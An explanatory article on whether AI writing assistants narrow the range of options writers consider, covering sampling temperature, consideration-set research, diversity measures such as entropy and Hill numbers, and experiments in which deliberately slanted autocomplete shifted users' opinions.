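# Do AI writing assistants narrow the range of options people consider?

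## AI writing assistants and the options a writer considers

An AI writing assistant is a program that proposes, revises or drafts text. Most run on a large language model, a system trained on an enormous body of text to continue or answer the text it receives. People use them for emails, essays, work reports and letters to officials. YouGov's *Who uses AI to write?* reports that 17% of Americans wrote with AI at least weekly in 2026, up from 12% in an earlier poll, and that 51% never do.

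Suppose one of those weekly users is writing to the town council about drivers who cut through a residential street every morning to avoid a slow junction. The resident types "The council should" and stops to think. After a second or two, grey text appears at the cursor: "install speed bumps to slow drivers down and keep children safe". The proposal is sensible, and the resident can accept it with one key. The resident may have had speed bumps in mind all along. But the council could also close the street to through traffic during the school run, retime the lights at the junction so that avoiding it saves no time, put up a camera, or do nothing. The resident might have thought of some of these half a minute later. The finished letter mentions only speed bumps, and nobody can tell from it whether the resident considered the alternatives and rejected them or never thought of them.

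### Inline suggestions, rewriting and chat

The grey text is an inline suggestion, which the assistant offers at the cursor while the user writes and which the user can accept, change or ignore. Inline suggestions are the most common way for AI text to enter people's writing, according to *Reactive Writers* (Bhat, Aubin Le Quéré and colleagues, 2026). Early versions served mainly to speed up typing and typically offered one to three words, which is seldom enough to propose an idea. Current ones can offer a sentence or more, which is easily enough.

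An AI model asked to improve an existing text can change the writer's position, even when the request covers grammar alone. In *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026) gave three commercial models essays on self-driving cars that 86 students had written in 2021, before ChatGPT, together with comments from a human expert. The models' edits changed the meaning more than the students' own revisions did. One student had written that the perks of the cars "do not outweigh the persistent cons". Asked to fix only the grammar, a model changed this to say that the drawbacks do not outweigh the benefits, and it deleted the "perhaps" before the student's conclusion.

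Chatbots are the least structured kind of assistant. The resident could ask one what councils usually do about cut-through traffic and get ten measures back, several of them new to the resident, so an assistant can add options as well as crowd them out. Abdulhai and colleagues also asked 100 people to write about whether money leads to happiness, and gave 55 of them a chatbot without telling them how to use it. Some asked it for ideas and arguments. Others had it expand a passage, finish an essay they had begun, review a draft or write the whole thing, and twelve would not let it generate their essay at all. A figure for how many people "use AI to write" therefore includes some habits that could increase the variety of options and others that could reduce it.

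### How the model picks the next words

All these forms of help rest on one operation. The model takes in the text so far as a series of tokens (words or pieces of words) and computes a score for every token that could come next. A standard formula turns the scores into probabilities:

p_i = exp(z_i / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T)

Here z_i is the score of token i, the sum runs over all possible tokens, and T is the sampling temperature, which the developer or sometimes the user sets. The program draws one token at random according to these probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the procedure.

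Suppose only three words could follow "The council should", and at temperature 1 the model gives "install" a probability of 60%, "close" 30% and "retime" 10%. At temperature 0.5 the probabilities become about 78%, 20% and 2%, and at temperature 2 they become about 47%, 33% and 19%. As the temperature approaches zero, the model picks "install" every time, and two neighbours who type the same opening get the same proposal. A higher temperature makes the wording vary more, but not necessarily the proposals. For example, "install speed bumps" and "put in speed humps" make the same request in different words.

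A language model can also give a phrase a high probability even if most people would not have written it. After the initial training, developers usually train a model further, often on people's ratings of its answers, and this changes which continuations are likely. Bhat and colleagues point out that even an assistant nobody meant to slant has to present some framings, examples and arguments rather than others.

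### Options and opinions

An option is a distinct course of action, or a distinct position, that a person could take on a question. Two wordings of one proposal are one option. Kalis, Kaiser and Mojzisch (2013), in *Why we should talk about option generation in decision-making research*, define the term more narrowly, as a person's mental representation of a candidate for action. An option in their sense need not be feasible, so someone who thinks of visiting a museum tomorrow, unaware that it will be closed, has still generated one. An option also differs from a goal, such as a quieter street, because a person intends to achieve a goal but may not intend to pursue a given option. A plan is different again, because it usually follows a decision and sets out the steps.

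An option can also contain narrower options. In one of their examples, a person first chooses among camping, a cruise and a rented cottage, and then among cottages in France or Germany. Similarly, "slow the cars down" includes "speed bumps" and "a camera", so anyone counting options must first choose a level of detail.

A person's considered options are the ones they think of and weigh, whether or not they write them down or choose them. Their expressed options are the ones that appear in the text. Expressed options are an imperfect sign of considered ones. The resident may have weighed a camera and left it out, or may have accepted the speed bumps with a keystroke without ever weighing them. Asking people directly is also imperfect, because their answers depend on how one asks. *Measuring consideration sets through recall or recognition* (2004) covered 670 households and found that people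 who picked the brands they would consider from a list chose more brands than people who named them from memory.

The range of options a person considers is different from the opinion they end up holding. Suppose a resident favours speed bumps from the start. Writing alone, they would also have thought of the camera and the road closure and rejected both, but with the assistant they think of neither. A survey afterwards would find no change in attitude, even though the number of options considered has fallen from three to one. A person's opinion can also change a lot because they saw more options, as when a chatbot lists eight measures and the resident learns that retiming the lights is possible and decides to support that instead.

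### Consideration sets

Marketing researchers began to draw this distinction in the 1960s. In their theory of how buyers choose brands, Howard and Sheth called the few brands that are real alternatives for a buyer the "evoked set". It is a fraction of the brands the buyer has heard of, and may be quite different for another buyer. Later writers mostly call it the consideration set. *An Evaluation Cost Model of Consideration Sets* (Hauser and Wernerfelt, 1990) cites a median consideration set of four shampoos, at a time when shops sold more than thirty. It also reports an earlier analysis by Hauser in which knowing which brands people considered accounted for 78% of the explainable uncertainty in a model of consumer choice, and their measured preferences among those brands accounted for the other 22%.

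Small sets need not come from laziness. In the model that Hauser and Wernerfelt propose, a consumer who already considers n brands adds another only if

E[max(u_1, …, u_n, u_n+1)] − E[max(u_1, …, u_n)] > d_n+1

where u is the usefulness of each brand on a given occasion, E is the expected value, and d is the cost of thinking about one more. In words: the improvement in the best available choice has to repay the effort.

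Invented numbers show what the rule would imply for the letter to the council. Suppose each idea the resident could come up with is equally likely to be worth 10 points or 0, and thinking one through takes effort equivalent to 1 point. The best of one idea is worth 5 points on average, the best of two 7.5, the best of three 8.75 and the best of four 9.375. The fourth idea adds less than 1 point, so a sensible resident stops at three. Now suppose an assistant supplies, with no effort from the resident, a proposal that the resident judges to be worth 9. Thinking through another idea would raise the expected best by only 0.5, to 9.5, so the resident stops at the assistant's proposal. If that judgement is sound, the resident is better off, with 9 points rather than the 5.75 left after subtracting the effort of thinking through three ideas. But if a thousand neighbours see the same suggestion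 and reason in the same way, the council receives a thousand letters about speed bumps.

Effort is only part of the explanation. Seeing one item can also make others harder to remember. In five experiments, each with a different kind of product, Alba and Chattopadhyay (1986), in *Salience Effects in Brand Recall*, made a single brand prominent and found that people then recalled fewer of its competitors. Miniard, Unnava and Bhatla (1991), in *Investigating the recall inhibition effect*, found that this interference did not extend to the brand a person liked best. A person can therefore keep the same opinion while forgetting the alternatives. Nedungadi (1990), in *Recall and Consumer Consideration Sets*, showed how choices can change while evaluations stay the same, since a person may pick a brand partly because a better-liked one didn't come to mind.

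These results are about remembering product names. A writer may have to work out a traffic policy rather than remember one, so the interference may not be as strong.

### Coming up with options

Psychologists who study open problems ask people to produce the options themselves. In *Option generation in decision making*, Del Missier, Visentini and Mäntylä (2015) tested whether listing options depends mainly on memory. They gave 141 students six minutes to list ways of solving a parking problem in the centre of a medium-sized city, and set two more problems, on fundraising and saving energy. Raters treated new car parks "outside the center" and "in non-central areas" as one option. On the parking problem, tests of memory, reasoning and verbal fluency, together with the students' knowledge of the subject, explained about 6% of the differences in how many options people produced. Adding a test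 of inventiveness, in which students thought up uses for objects such as a brick, raised that to about 26%.

When students listed more options, their best option was better, but the average quality of their options was lower. A longer list therefore mostly helps people who can tell which option is good, and having fewer options is not necessarily a loss.

People tend to list only some of their options even without an assistant. In *Ability and Expertise in Act Generation*, Engelmann and Gettys (1983) asked twelve psychology graduate students how their department could go on attracting talented students, a subject they knew well, and let them continue until they had twice said they were out of ideas. Together they produced 180 distinct actions, but the average participant thought of 26, about one in seven. Engelmann and Gettys argue that skill in judging options cannot make up for this, since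 people cannot choose an action they did not think of.

Phillips, Morris and Cushman (2019), in *How we know what not to think*, reviewed research from several fields and concluded that people by default consider actions that are likely and generally valuable. Morris, Phillips and colleagues (2021) studied how options come to mind in nine experiments with 3,972 people. Liu and Gershman (2025), in *Action subsampling supports policy compression in large action spaces*, describe the resulting account as a two-stage process in which a few generally useful actions come to mind and the person then works out which of them suits the situation. For the resident, speed bumps might come to mind in the first stage because they are a common answer to fast traffic, and the resident would consider in the second stage whether they suit this street.

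Srinivasan, Acierno and Phillips (2022), in *The shape of option generation in open-ended decision problems*, asked 477 people to list six or eight things they could do in situations such as a partner needing a medicine the couple cannot afford. They compared the answers using embeddings, lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning. Different people's first options resembled one another, and their later ones grew further apart. People also rated their later options lower. The trend appeared in all three experiments, but the measure averages each person's answers over several unrelated problems, so it is a poor guide to how much people differ on any one problem.

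If the pattern holds for letters to the council, the timing of a suggestion could matter a good deal. An assistant that leads writers to stop after the first idea would keep them from reaching later ideas, which vary most from person to person. Writers might reach more of those later ideas if the assistant supplied the obvious one and they kept going. Both possibilities are guesses, because nobody in these experiments wrote with an assistant.

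### Three separate questions

Claims that AI writing assistants "narrow thinking" combine three separate questions: whether the option a person favours changes, whether one person considers fewer options, and whether many people end up with the same ones. Each needs its own test, because evidence on one does not settle the others.

In a hypothetical example, four neighbours write to the council without help, and each thinks of a different measure: speed bumps, a camera, a road closure or new timings for the lights. Individual variety, the number of different options that one person considers, is one. Group variety, the number that they consider between them, is four. If all four use an assistant that shows them the first three measures, and they consider only those, individual variety rises to three and group variety falls to three. This is a small case of convergence, which is a fall in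 group variety because people's options become more alike. Three of the neighbours can still favour the same measure as before, so a survey of opinions would detect little change. The fourth has to favour something else because new timings for the lights are no longer among the options anyone considers, so no letter mentions them.

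## Measuring the variety of options for one person and for a group

In the example of the four neighbours, we knew which options each of them considered. In a real study, a researcher has to find that out, decide which answers are the same option in different words, and choose a statistic. These decisions can determine whether an assistant appears to narrow or widen people's options.

### Collecting the options

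The most direct method is free listing, in which the researcher asks people to write down every option they can think of. Del Missier and colleagues told their students to put each option on a new line, describe it briefly but precisely, and keep searching even when they felt they had run out. These instructions produce long lists, but the lists show what a person can come up with on request. The resident writing to the council gets no such encouragement, and might list six measures for a researcher after weighing only one for the letter. Paying people may not lengthen the lists much. Engelmann and Gettys cite a 1982 experiment in which substantial cash incentives improved neither the number nor the quality of the actions people proposed.

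A researcher can instead read the letter and mark each proposal in it. This does not disturb the writer, but it finds only the options the writer put in the letter. The researcher also needs a rule for sentences such as "a camera would cost too much", which is evidence that the writer considered a camera, even though the writer opposes one. Recording each option separately from the writer's view of it helps.

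A language model can do the marking when there are thousands of letters. In *What and Whose Knowledge?*, Wright, Masud and colleagues (2025) studied how varied the factual claims in AI answers are. They had a language model split each answer into claims, three sentences at a time, and compared three sets of instructions for doing so. A second language model judged the results, after the researchers had checked its ratings against people's. The instructions they chose produced the best claims, rated 4.69 out of 5, but missed an average of 0.25 relevant claims per passage. Another set scored 4.58 and missed 0.06. Wright and colleagues cared more about accurate claims than about complete lists. A study of lost options has reason to put completeness first, because an option the model misses looks the same in the results as one the writer never had.

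In a recognition test, the researcher draws up a list of options beforehand, and the writer later ticks the ones that came to mind. As with the brands in the household survey, people will probably tick more options than they would name from memory. Some of the extra options will be ones they considered but forgot to mention, and others will seem obvious only once people read them. The researcher can roughly estimate how often people tick options they didn't consider by adding a few plausible ones that hardly anyone thinks of. Because the list itself supplies ideas, writers must not see it until they have finished the letter and any free listing.

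### Deciding whether two options are the same

"Install speed bumps" and "put in speed humps" are easy to match, but "calm the traffic" is harder. The traditional solution is to write down rules and have two people apply them separately, without knowing which letters came from people with an assistant. Their raw rate of agreement can be flattering, so researchers often report Cohen's kappa:

kappa = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

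Here p_o is the share of cases on which the coders agree, and p_e is the share on which they would agree by chance. Suppose two coders look at 100 pairs of proposals. Each calls 90 "different", and they agree on 90 pairs. If they assigned the labels at random in the same proportions, they would agree on about 82% (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1). Kappa is therefore (0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or 0.44, on a scale where 0 is chance-level agreement and 1 is perfect agreement.

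Wright and colleagues automated this step. Their program treated two claims as the same if each implied the other. It would keep "install speed bumps" and "slow the cars down" separate, because there are other ways to slow cars. The program added a claim to a group as soon as it matched one member, so small differences could add up until a group contained claims that did not match each other. The researchers used a second procedure to break up large groups. In a check, about 14% of the similar claims that the program had left out of a group belonged in it. Each of these errors can make one option count as two. Two human annotators agreed 87% of the time on whether a claim belonged in a group, but their ratings of the groups' quality had a correlation of only 0.44.

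Comparing embeddings takes less work. The usual measure is cosine similarity, which is 1 when two embeddings point in the same direction and close to 0 when they are unrelated. In *A Cognitive Framework for Idea Diversity in Large Language Models*, Deng, Brucks and Toubia (2026) give two examples that cast doubt on using any similarity cut-off to decide whether two texts express the same option. Two people's suggestions to eat more fruit, which mean nearly the same thing, had a similarity of 0.37. A smart kettlebell and a smart jump rope, which a language model had described in similar terms, had a similarity of 0.71. A cut-off low enough to count the two fruit suggestions as one option would also count the kettlebell and the jump rope as one.

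Deng and colleagues therefore sorted ideas for fitness products into 28 categories: nine areas of fitness, nine psychological needs and ten forms of product. But broad categories can hide losses. Two of their sets of 990 ideas from a language model each covered 27 of the 28 categories, although one contained 208 different combinations of area, need and form and the other only 164. If a coder sorted the letters to the council into "slow the cars down" and "send them elsewhere", the camera could vanish from every letter without changing the number of categories covered, as long as someone still asked for speed bumps. Very fine categories have the opposite problem, because speed bumps at the north and south ends of the street count as different options.

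Coding ideas at two or more levels of detail is a reasonable compromise. *StructSim* (2026) describes an automated version that compares ideas by purpose, mechanism and implementation. Letters with the same purpose may still propose different ways to achieve it.

### Turning a list into a number

Suppose 100 residents write to the council, and each letter makes one proposal.

| Proposal | Letters | Share, p | −p ln p |
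|---|---|---|---|
| Speed bumps | 70 | 0.70 | 0.250 |
| Camera | 15 | 0.15 | 0.285 |
| Road closure | 10 | 0.10 | 0.230 |
| No change | 4 | 0.04 | 0.129 |
| New timings for the lights | 1 | 0.01 | 0.046 |

The simplest statistic is the number of distinct options, which is five. It counts a proposal made in 70 letters the same as a proposal made in one.

Coverage is the share of a reference list that turns up in what people write:

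coverage = k / K

where K is the number of options on the list and k is the number of them that appear. If a traffic engineer has listed ten workable measures and the letters mention five of them, coverage is 50%. The advantage over a plain count is that the researcher knows which options are missing. The disadvantage is that an idea the engineer did not foresee counts for nothing. Full coverage isn't a sensible target for one person either, since, as Kalis and colleagues point out, there is an almost infinite number of things a person could do at any moment, and people do not consider most of them.

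Coverage can also include partial matches. In *StructSim*, each concept's score is the strength of its best match among the ideas. If three ideas match a concept with strengths of 0.8, 0.7 and 0.2, the concept contributes 0.8 rather than the sum, 1.7, so repeating an idea adds little to the total.

Neither the count nor coverage reflects how unevenly the letters are spread. Shannon entropy does:

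H = −Σ p_i ln p_i

where p_i is the share of letters that propose option i. One can think of it as the average surprise on opening a letter. A letter about speed bumps is hardly surprising and a letter about the lights is very surprising, but few letters are about the lights. H is zero when every letter makes the same proposal, and for a given number of options it is highest when all are equally common. For the 100 letters, the last column of the table adds up to about 0.94.

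That number means little by itself, so it helps to convert it into the effective number of options:

effective number = exp(H)

Here the effective number is exp(0.94), or about 2.56. The five proposals are so unevenly spread that the letters are only as varied as a set with about two and a half equally common proposals. The conversion also makes comparisons easier to interpret. Going from ten equally common options to twenty raises H by only 30%, from 2.30 to 3.00, but doubles the effective number. Wright and colleagues chose the effective number over plain entropy for this reason.

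Ecologists, who count species rather than proposals, went through a long argument about such statistics. *A survey of diversity quantification in natural language processing* (2025) recounts how they defined dozens of measures, until one of them complained that species diversity had become a "nonconcept". A growing number later settled on Hill numbers, a family that includes both the plain count and exp(H):

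D_q = (Σ p_i^q)^(1/(1−q))

At q = 0 this is the number of options. As q approaches 1 it becomes exp(H), and at q = 2 it is 1 / Σ p_i². For the letters the three values are 5, 2.56 and 1.91. *How to partition diversity* (Reeve, Leinster and colleagues, 2014) explains that rare options count for less as q increases.

The effective number gives little weight to rare options, which is a serious weakness if the rare option is the good one. Suppose retiming the lights is the only measure that would work, and its one supporter accepts an assistant's suggestion to ask for speed bumps instead. The number of options falls from five to four, but the effective number falls only from 2.56 to 2.43, or about 5%. The effective number can even rise when an option disappears. If an assistant spread the 100 letters evenly over the four remaining proposals, the effective number would be 4, but the council would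 still not hear about retiming the lights.

A researcher who can have experts judge the options beforehand can weight coverage by their value:

weighted coverage = Σ v_i x_i / Σ v_i

where v_i is the value of option i, and x_i is 1 if the option appears and 0 if it does not. If the experts give the lights 10 points and the other four measures 2 each, losing the lights cuts weighted coverage from 100% to 44%. The figure is only as good as the experts' judgement, which is a strong reason to fix the values before anyone sees the letters.

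### Measuring distance instead of counting

Many studies skip the coding and calculate how far apart the texts are. *Tracing the Influence of Retrieved Literature on Scientific Ideation in LLMs* (2026) gives the formula for the mean pairwise distance between N texts:

D = [2 / (N(N − 1))] Σ_(i<j) (1 − z_i · z_j)

Here z_i is the embedding of text i, scaled to length 1, so z_i · z_j is the cosine similarity of texts i and j. The formula subtracts each pair's similarity from 1 and averages the results over all pairs.

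The mean distance between letters combines the number of options with how different they are, so a group with two options can score higher than a group with ten. Suppose half the letters from a large group ask for the street to be closed and the other half ask for no change, and the two proposals are a distance of 1 apart. Two letters picked at random differ half the time, so the mean distance is 0.5. If another large group's letters are spread evenly over ten measures that are each 0.5 apart, two letters differ 90% of the time, and the mean distance is 0.45.

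In *Measuring Data Diversity with Embeddings*, Su, Wegmann and colleagues (2026) separate three components of diversity: the number of categories, how evenly the items are spread across them, and how different the categories are. They tested 21 measures on sets of 10,000 simulated points or Wikipedia sentences, varying one component at a time. No measure responded to one component alone. Su and colleagues advise against using mean pairwise distance, which several other measures outperformed on all three components. It detected a more even spread well with one embedding model but poorly with another, and it detected extra topics poorly with both.

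Mean pairwise distance did better when tested against human judgment. In *Diversity Collapse in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026), five experts compared sets of proposals in pairs, and it matched their choice of the more diverse set in 81% of cases. Another measure, the Vendi Score, matched their choice in 87%. Mean distance therefore follows people's overall impression of variety fairly well, but a small change in it is weak evidence that an option has been lost or gained.

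The Vendi Score is an effective number that takes similarity into account. Reeve and colleagues describe another, which at q = 1 is

D = exp(−Σ_i p_i ln(Σ_j Z_ij p_j))

where Z_ij is the similarity between options i and j, from 0 to 1. Two equally common proposals with nothing in common count as two options. If their similarity is 0.8, they count as only 1.11. This removes the need to decide whether speed bumps and raised crossings are the same option, though someone still has to decide how similar they are.

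### One person's variety and the group's

All of these statistics can describe one person's list or a whole group's. To connect the two levels, ecologists treat the total variety of a landscape as the average variety of its sites multiplied by the variation between them. Jost (2007), in *Partitioning diversity into independent alpha and beta components*, worked out the mathematics. Applied to people, the rule is:

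group variety = average individual variety × variation between people

Suppose four people each name three options, and none of their options overlap. With an assistant, all four name the same five.

| | Average individual variety | Variation between people | Group variety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without the assistant | 3 | 4 | 12 |
| With the assistant | 5 | 1 | 5 |

When the lists all have the same length, variation between people ranges from 1, if everyone has the same list, to the number of people, if no two lists overlap. The assistant increased the variety of options by two thirds for individuals but cut it by more than half in the pooled lists, so a researcher who looked only at individuals would reach the opposite conclusion from one who pooled the lists.

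The same split works for effective numbers. If everyone counts equally, average individual variety is exp(H̄), where H̄ is the mean of the individual entropies. Group variety is the effective number for the pooled lists. Dividing group variety by average individual variety gives the variation between people.

Some ecologists split variety by adding the components instead of multiplying them, so that the twelve options above become 3 + 9. Reeve and colleagues note the lack of consensus and argue that the useful information is in the scores of the separate subgroups. Their argument makes sense for writing assistants, because an average over four people can stay high even if the one person with unusual ideas has lost them. A score for how distinctive each person's list is would show that loss.

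Deng and colleagues measure variety between people by comparing only each person's first idea, which no earlier idea could have limited. To measure variety within a person, they track how many new categories each further idea adds, over ten ideas. In studies of writing assistants, these measures could help researchers tell whether a suggestion gives everyone the same starting point or stops people from moving on to new categories.

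A larger group will usually produce more options, so researchers comparing groups should use groups of equal size or repeatedly draw equal-sized samples from each. One person who offers many ideas can also dominate a group's pool of options. Azad and Baten (2026) address this in *Ex Ante Evaluation of AI-Induced Idea Diversity Collapse* by drawing people at random and then drawing one idea from each.

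Even equal samples can understate a difference, because a varied group has more rare options that the sample has not yet picked up. Wright and colleagues estimate how complete each sample is from the options that appear only once or twice:

completeness = 1 − (f_1 / n) × [(n − 1) f_1 / ((n − 1) f_1 + 2 f_2)]

where n is the number of times anyone mentions an option, f_1 is the number of options with exactly one mention and f_2 the number with exactly two. With 100 mentions, ten options that appear once and five that appear twice, completeness is about 0.90. In other words, about 10% of further mentions would be of options not yet in the sample. Wright and colleagues then shrink every sample to the completeness of the least complete one before comparing them.

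Pairwise distances are not independent observations, because each text belongs to many pairs. A hundred texts form 4,950 pairs, and one odd text affects 99 of them. An ordinary significance test would therefore make the result look more certain than it is. Jo and Raghavan (2026), in *Incentives Shape How Humans Co-Create with Generative AI*, instead recalculate the group's average with each participant left out in turn and use the changes to estimate the uncertainty.

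### Text length and writing style

Longer texts have room for more options. *Voice-based debate with an AI adversary is associated with increased divergent ideation* (2026) cut each text into overlapping 50-word passages to measure its variety of meaning, and found a correlation of 0.943 between that variety and word count. It then removed the part of the variety that word count could predict and analysed the remainder.

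That correction makes sense when differences in length are incidental, but it is less clearly right for a writing assistant, which may change the options partly by changing how much people write. Suppose the resident writes 150 words alone and mentions two options, but writes 300 words with the assistant and mentions three. The number of options has risen by half, while the number per 100 words has fallen from 1.33 to 1. The council still gets more options from the assisted letter, so both numbers are worth reporting. Jo and Raghavan avoided most of the problem by setting word limits of 250 to 350 words for a short story and 100 to 125 for a product pitch. However, a tight limit may force people to leave out options they considered.

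Style is harder to remove. An assistant can give everyone's letters the same polished tone while the proposals stay as different as before, and embeddings may then indicate that the proposals have converged when they haven't. It can also phrase one proposal in ten different ways, which makes a group look more varied than it is. The choice of measure changes results considerably. Azad and Baten compared a language model's ideas for unusual uses of everyday objects with people's. The model's ideas were 31% as diverse as people's when measured by embeddings, but 72% as diverse when measured by how often two answers expressed the same underlying use. The two scales are not strictly comparable, but Deng and colleagues similarly found that the gap between people and a model was two to three times as large with an embedding measure as with their categories.

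Comparing effects across experiments is risky because studies use different measures. *Generative AI and Creativity* (Holzner, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) reviewed 28 studies, whose measures include creativity ratings, cosine similarity and flexibility scores. A creativity rating may not reflect variety, since a hundred people can each submit the same excellent idea.

To address this problem, Jo and Raghavan chose eleven measures before they collected their data. Seven used embeddings, some from models designed to capture style, and four used wording. In the short-story experiment, the wording measures showed almost no remaining difference between the finished stories of people with and without AI, but the embedding measures still showed one. They take this to mean that the stories written with AI remained more alike in narrative structure and style, even though people had varied the words.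 Similarity of style doesn't matter, though, for a letter to the council.

Researchers can reduce the influence of style by restating each text in plain, uniform language before comparing the texts. Azad and Baten did something similar with stories by comparing plot summaries, and the gap between the models and people shrank but did not close. A coder could reduce each letter to short statements such as "install a camera" and count those. If the embeddings of the full letters have moved closer together but the list of statements is as long and as evenly spread as before, the assistant has probably changed how people write rather than which options they propose.

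## Checking whether suggestions change opinions

The largest experiments with inline suggestions measured people's opinions after they wrote, not the options they considered. The experiments are good evidence that suggestions influence people, and some of their details are relevant to whether writers with an assistant think of fewer options.

### One question about social media

In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023) asked 1,506 people in the United States to reply to a post on a mock discussion page, writing at least five sentences on whether social media is good for society. A control group of 507 wrote alone, 508 had an assistant that argued for social media, and 491 had one that argued against it. Both were opinionated assistants, meaning that experimenters had set them up to favour one side. About a second and a half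 after a writer stopped typing, a suggestion began to appear letter by letter, and the writer could accept it one word at a time.

The assistant ran on GPT-3, an early large language model from OpenAI. To slant its suggestions, the researchers put a hidden instruction before the writer's text, telling the model to explain why social media is good (or bad). If the writer argued strongly for the other side, its suggestions still followed the writer's view, so the researchers added a second hidden instruction just before the writer's latest sentence. With both instructions, 86% of the full sentences the model suggested took the intended side, but only 62% of its completions did when the writer had already begun the sentence. An ordinary assistant has no such instructions and may tend to continue whatever the writer has started. That could leave the writer's opinion unchanged while keeping them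 on their first idea.

A separate group of 500 people then labelled the sentences as arguing that social media is good, bad, both or neither. When more than one person labelled a sentence, they agreed 84% of the time, with a kappa of 0.76. In the control group, 28% of sentences argued that social media is good and 38% that it is bad. The researchers estimate that each assistant made people about twice as likely to argue for its side.

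Participants earned $1.50 for about six minutes' work, so some may have accepted suggested text just to finish sooner. Haste seems to explain part of the result. On a scale from −1 (bad) to 1 (good), the replies of people who took less than 160 seconds differed from the control group's by 0.38, compared with 0.20 for people who took four to six minutes. But most people did not just accept one suggestion after another. On average, participants wrote 63% of their sentences without accepting any suggested text and accepted only 11.5% of them whole. About one person in four accepted nothing.

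After the writing task, participants answered a survey that asked whether social media is, overall, good for society. In the control group, 35% said it was, compared with 45% of the people whose assistant had argued that it was. The effect size, d, is the gap between two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how much individual answers vary. It was 0.22 for the favourable assistant and 0.19 for the critical one. If the answers followed a bell curve, a d of 0.22 would mean that the average person with the favourable assistant rated social media more highly than about 59% of the control group, instead of 50%. That is a small change in one person, but it could matter a lot if millions of people use the same assistant.

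Jakesch and colleagues did not ask for opinions before the task, because people who have just stated a view may feel bound by it. Random assignment makes the groups comparable, so the difference in their average opinions is still good evidence that the suggestions changed opinions, but we cannot tell which people changed their minds. The experiment also covered only one question, which the researchers chose partly because entrenched views were unlikely to interfere.

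### Suggestions compared with a list of the same arguments

Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and colleagues addressed several of these gaps with two experiments on 2,582 people in *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users' Attitudes on Societal Issues* (2026). Dolan (2026) describes both experiments in *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics*. In the first, 1,485 people wrote a short essay about standardized tests in education. Some wrote alone, while others saw suggestions of about 24 words from GPT-3.5, which the researchers had set up to favour testing. A third group had no assistant but read a list of the model's arguments before they started. The survey afterwards included questions on unrelated topics to make the study's purpose harder to guess.

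People rated their opinion from 1 ("no") to 5 ("yes"), with 3 meaning "not sure", according to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*. Those who wrote with the assistant ended up almost half a point closer to its position than the control group did.

The list had a weaker effect than the assistant. An earlier version of the work, *Bias in AI Autocomplete Suggestions Leads to Attitude Shift on Societal Issues*, concludes that the information in the suggestions does not fully explain their influence. This is plausible, but people read the list once, before they began writing, whereas the assistant kept suggesting ways to continue their sentences as they wrote. The difference could come from repetition or timing as well as from writing with an assistant. A list that stayed on the screen during writing would be a closer comparison.

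Opinions also shifted among the roughly 30% of people who accepted none of the suggested words. This group is not a random sample, because people chose whether to accept suggestions. In the 2023 experiment, people who disagreed with the assistant accepted less of its text. If the same was true here, the people who accepted nothing would have started out further from the assistant's side than average, which would make a shift harder to detect. Selection alone is therefore unlikely to have produced the result. Still, someone who accepts nothing may have read every suggestion. The resident writing to the council could reject a sentence about speed bumps and then write a paragraph about them in their own words.

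The second experiment measured opinions weeks before the writing task, so the researchers could compare each person's answer with their own earlier one. The 1,097 participants wrote about the death penalty, voting rights for people with felony convictions, genetically modified organisms or fracking, with suggestions from GPT-4. When one participant typed "In my view", for example, the assistant continued that the death penalty should be illegal because it violates the Eighth Amendment. The suggestions leaned liberal on some topics and conservative on others. Again, people with the assistant moved towards its side, and the control group did not move. This makes it much harder to attribute the 2023 result to something peculiar to social media as a topic. Each topic had about 270 people on average, divided among several conditions, so the evidence on any single topic is weaker than the evidence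 from all four combined.

### Warnings and ordinary assistants

In these experiments, about three-quarters of the people who received suggestions called them "reasonable and balanced", and most denied that the assistant had influenced them. The researchers therefore expected that people would resist the suggestions if they knew about the slant. In the second experiment, they warned some participants before writing and told others immediately afterwards. Neither approach reduced the shift, as the senior researcher, Mor Naaman, told Scientific American (*AI autocomplete doesn't just change how you write*).

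Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues (2026), in *How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions*, also got a disappointing result, though they measured a different outcome. They gave 669 people in Britain an AI-written paragraph to edit until it reflected their own opinion. Some first had to acknowledge a pop-up warning, for instance that AI tends to make people's political opinions seem more extreme. The pop-ups had no reliable effect on how many people edited the paragraph (about 23% without a warning) or on how many preferred it to what they had written themselves.

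One possible reason is that a warning gives people a reason to distrust a text but doesn't suggest any alternatives. A resident who learns that the assistant favours speed bumps may rate speed bumps lower and still not think of retiming the traffic lights. If so, even a warning that did protect people's opinions might not widen the range of options they consider.

The work by Röttger and colleagues is also useful because they used three commercial models with no instruction to take a side. Jakesch and colleagues gave their model a strong slant to find out what such a model could do, and they point out that most deployed models will have less definite opinions. In the main study by Röttger and colleagues, 1,501 people each gave their views on three political propositions, and a model wrote a paragraph for each from the person's numerical rating, bullet points or own finished paragraph. Other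 people then read the texts without knowing who or what had written them. When AI had helped, they judged the writers to be 4.5 points more extreme on a 100-point scale and 7.8 points more confident.

Most of the writers had said they did not want AI to make their views look more extreme, yet they preferred the AI paragraph to their own 63% of the time. So an ordinary assistant can change the opinion a text conveys, and writers will often accept the change. The researchers did not test whether the writers' own opinions changed. They also did not count the proposals in the paragraphs, which can stay the same even when the text sounds more extreme.

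### How long a shift lasts

Neither study of inline suggestions followed people for weeks or months after they had written. Experiments in which people chat with a model instructed to change their minds give some idea of what might happen over that time. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports three such experiments with 76,977 people in Britain. A month after people talked to GPT-4o, 36% to 42% of the original effect remained. A conversation also changed opinions more than a 200-word message did, by 41% with GPT-4o and 52% with GPT-4.5. That resembles the gap between the assistant and the list of arguments, and has the same ambiguity, because a conversation can also contain more arguments than a short message.

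Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, followed participants for longer. They compared AI models with human persuaders, including 56 elite debaters, in conversations that lasted a median of 14 minutes, and the models were more persuasive. Five to ten months later, the researchers surveyed 2,782 of the participants again. Among these people, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points on a 100-point scale to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which was too small to distinguish from zero.

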